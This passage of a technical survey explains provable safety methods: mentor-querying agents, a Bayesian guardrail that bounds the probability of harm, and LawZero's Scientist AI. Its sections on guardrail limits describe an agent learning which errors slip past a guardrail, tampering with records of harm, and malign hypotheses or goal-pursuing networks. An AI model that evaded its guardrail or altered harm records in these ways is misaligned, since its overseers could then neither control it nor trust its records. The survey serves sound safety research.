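Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which gives about 450,000 wrong actions. With L = 1, local generalization limits the risk of each wrong action to 1 in 20,000, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over that many wrong actions, the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

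#### Which problems qualify

The agent needs to know something about the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. They use two measures of how hard a class is to learn. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force even the best learner to make, if the correct policy is in the class.

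Rules of the form "treat the patient if the score is above some cut-off" make up a class with a VC dimension of 1, because two scores can't receive every combination of decisions. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, since an opponent can keep choosing scores close to the unknown cut-off. The theorem holds for any inputs if a class has a finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds for a class with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are random enough that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a fixed reference distribution. The authors don't know whether it holds for every class with a finite VC dimension when an opponent chooses the inputs, though it does for some.

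The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. It asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weights of policies whose answer differed from the mentor's. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and follows it only if the mentor chose the same action for a similar enough earlier input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

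Learning from the random questions keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps the extra risk from each mistake low. The proof multiplies these two quantities to show that, with a suitable distance threshold, the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also goes to zero.

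#### How many questions?

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues lowered the limit on the number of questions, but their limit on the extra risk shrinks slightly more slowly than before as T grows. The extra risk and the share of steps with a question are both at most T^(−1/(2n+2)) times terms that depend on the problem. The table shows only the power of T.

| Dimensions of the input space (n) | Factor after a million steps | Steps until the factor reaches 1% |
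|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent has to ask questions throughout the input space, and the number of separate regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The authors acknowledge this and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

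#### Earning reward as well

The 2025 paper also solves a version of Heaven or Hell with infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent's actions affect which states it visits. The agent's total reward over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again multiplied by factors that depend on the problem. The average shortfall per step therefore goes to zero as T grows. An agent that fell into Hell on its first step would fall short by almost T, so the chance of this must also go to zero.

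The algorithm is the same as before. The agent never observes its payoffs, so they don't affect its behavior, and the earlier bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that measure how likely an action is to lead to any given set of states. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor on all of these must visit almost the same states. But unlike Kosoy's agent, it isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentor.

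A malign policy in the class could copy the mentor and then suggest something harmful. The agent would follow the suggestion only if the mentor had chosen the same action for a similar input, which can't be very dangerous under local generalization. This protection depends on how similarity is measured. In the chemical plant, opening the second valve is safe only if the first is closed, but the display looks the same whether the first is open or closed. An agent that sees only the display would treat the two situations as identical. Plaut and colleagues list the need for full observability and perfect distance measurements as limitations, and they say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage".

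### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

A guardrail is a program that checks the actions another agent proposes and rejects the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The limit holds however the agent chose the action, so the agent could be a trained network that nobody understands.

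The guardrail has a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action in any context. It keeps a top set by the conservative imitator's rule, under which a smaller α keeps more theories. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set.

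By the betting argument, the true theory's weight probably never falls below δw, so the theory stays in the top set. The highest estimate in that set therefore can't be lower than the true theory's estimate.

Suppose three theories have weights of 80%, 16% and 4% and give an action a 0.1%, 0.5% and 30% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.4%, so a guardrail that used the average and rejected anything above 5% would accept the action. With w = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, α has to be below 0.01, so the top set contains all three theories. The limit is then 30%, and the guardrail rejects the action.

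Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent samples from one fixed distribution. If all the theories make different predictions, the true one eventually outweighs the rest. From then on, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. In the example, that is the third theory, so the result is the same. The proof doesn't show how much data this takes, and an agent's experiences are rarely independent samples.

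Even if the chance of harm from each action is limited, the total chance of harm can grow large over the agent's lifetime. If every action has an independent 10% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 25 actions has about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten levers. Each lever has a visible label of ten random bits, and the game has one hidden string of ten bits. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where its label and the hidden string both have a 1, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to the average value of the best lever. Each pull of a lever whose average equals the threshold therefore has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The most profitable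 levers are the most dangerous. The game lasts up to 25 pulls, but an explosion ends it immediately.

There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, all equally likely at first, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the new guardrails with two others, one that used the average probability of harm and one that knew the hidden string.

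The top-set guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Between these extremes, it sometimes did slightly better than the guardrail that used the average and sometimes slightly worse. The simpler rule for independent samples was about as cautious as the top set with a low α, even though its assumptions don't hold in this game.

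Since w is 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing for any α above about 0.001. The researchers found that, with larger values of α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of safer actions. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

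#### What an approximate posterior must get right

The experiment doesn't test an approximate posterior, but the bound can still hold under some kinds of approximation error. If an approximation always gives the true theory at least a tenth of its correct weight, dividing α by ten keeps that theory in the top set, because the proof uses only the lower limit on its weight. The guardrail would then be more cautious. But if the approximation gives the true theory no weight, as a small sample often does, no positive α is low enough to keep it in the set.

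The harm estimates have to be accurate too. A network might estimate harm accurately on average but be wrong about the actions an agent proposes, particularly if the agent has learned which errors get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also say approximating the top set is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone", because it requires finding every plausible theory that predicts harm. They suggest training a network to propose such theories.

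Tampering with records of harm is a further problem. One theory might predict whether harm has happened, and another whether anyone records it. The two agree until someone tampers with the records, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then, like that of μ and μ_E. With a small enough α, both are probably in the top set as long as the records are accurate. The guardrail can therefore reject the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

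The theorem covers malign theories as long as the truth has enough prior weight, because an extra theory in the top set can only raise the estimate. But such a theory could make the guardrail reject everything. The paper gives no bound on how often this happens, and suggests adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building a larger system along these lines, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the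 ability to act. They design the system to be intelligent while limiting its goals and its ability to act.

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes contains a neural network, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

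The training data separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It should therefore learn that people lie and pursue their own interests, instead of learning to do so itself.

Developers must also never select a Predictor based on the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, and even comparing several versions after release and keeping the one whose predictions came true most often, since a predictor can improve that score by influencing events.

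#### A bound with two unknown numbers

The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as consistently underestimating the danger of every step in a plan. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. At any point in training,

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 wrong answers, and a random Predictor gives each of them with probability one half, independently of the others. Then R is about 10⁻³⁰, and even if C were a billion, the probability would be about 10⁻²¹.

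The argument depends on whether R and C are small. The wrong answers need not be independent, because a network that pursues a goal could produce all 100 of them with one mechanism, just as Xu's simulated reasoners need no extra program length to choose the moment of betrayal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such networks should still be rare among networks with the same loss, and that training should not favour them because it never rewards the consequences of an answer. But C could still be large if whatever makes a network good at prediction also tends to make it pursue goals. Nobody can measure either number yet, because the paper specifies requirements for the system rather than a complete design.

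The theorem also measures harm by the exact Bayesian posterior rather than by what would actually happen. This makes approximation easier to analyse, since an imperfect Predictor is one with a higher loss. But if malign hypotheses dominated the posterior, an honest Predictor would repeat their false predictions, and the result would still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues require a neutral prior and a posterior that recognizes the relevant dangers, but they leave open whether a real posterior would recognize them. They expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could carry out a difficult, harmful plan. Christiano argues that a short program can contain such a mechanism, and the universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, so counting the dangerous models doesn't answer his argument if they are shorter than the others.

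The new guardrail also differs from the 2024 one by using the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the example with three theories, it would start from 1.4% instead of 30%. Averages are much easier to learn, but a minority theory that happens to be right can no longer block an action. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins when the approximation is poor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent checks and operational controls.

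### Are the classes large enough for a capable agent?

The table compares these results with the three theorems about ideal agents.

| Result | Model class | Role of the mentor | Running time | Malign hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | An infinite class of Turing machines | Sometimes takes over for an episode | Incomputable | Covered eventually, if the Space Requirements Assumption holds |
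| Pessimistic agent | All world-models within a limit on time and memory | Acts when the agent defers | Exponential in the planning horizon, on top of a huge search for models | Covered, if μ_E has enough weight |
| Conservative imitator | Any countable set of policies that contains the demonstrator's | Sets the standard and answers questions | Computable for simple programs, but very slow | Covered, if the true policy has enough weight |
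| Kosoy: delegation | N models with finitely many states | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Fast for small N; each step checks actions against all N models | Covered, if the truth is one of the N |
| Plaut and colleagues: asking for help | A policy class of finite dimension, possibly infinite in size | Sets the standard and answers questions | Can be exponential in the dimension of the class | Covered by local generalization |
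| Bengio and colleagues: harm bound | Any countable set of theories that contains the truth | None | Fast only if the posterior is easy to calculate | Covered, if the truth has enough weight |
| Bengio and colleagues: Scientist AI | All causal models that language or code can describe | None | That of training and running a network | Assumed away in the posterior; argued to be rare among networks |

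One objection is that a class small enough for a practical proof is too weak for a capable agent. Plaut and colleagues raise this objection to Bayesian methods, saying that a finite set of possible environments is unrealistic for many real problems. Kosoy presents the finite set as a limit of the current analysis and expects that someone could derive bounds in terms of the number of states and actions instead. Such bounds would allow infinitely many models, but would not cover an environment as varied as the real world, where an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

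Plaut and colleagues answer the objection by allowing infinite policy classes and an unlimited range of inputs. Their restriction to classes of finite Littlestone dimension still allows large classes of neural networks. With two actions, a finite class of policies has a dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. The class of all networks with a given architecture and a million 16-bit parameters therefore has a dimension of at most 16 million, and some of those networks might be quite capable.

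For a dimension of 16 million, the leading term in the 2025 bound on extra risk falls below 1 only after about 10³⁶ steps, even if the inputs have a single dimension and L is 1. The algorithm also has to keep a weight for every policy in its approximating set. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million steps, the standard construction allows for up to 2 × 10⁵⁴ policies. So a computer can run this version of the algorithm only on small classes, although the theorem also covers large ones. Plaut and colleagues point to methods that avoid listing the policies, but leave applying them here to future work.

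Bengio's group would replace exact calculation with a trained network. That makes it feasible to use large classes of theories, but the 2024 bound then holds only if the network keeps the true theory in the top set and correctly estimates the probability of harm under that theory, which nobody has proved for any trained network. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using partial theories, which describe how something could go wrong without modelling the rest of the world, as people often do. For example, "This valve will burst above a certain pressure" is enough to veto an action and is far shorter than a model of the whole plant. The betting argument would need a new form, because a partial theory doesn't assign a probability to all the data, and infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to provide that form.
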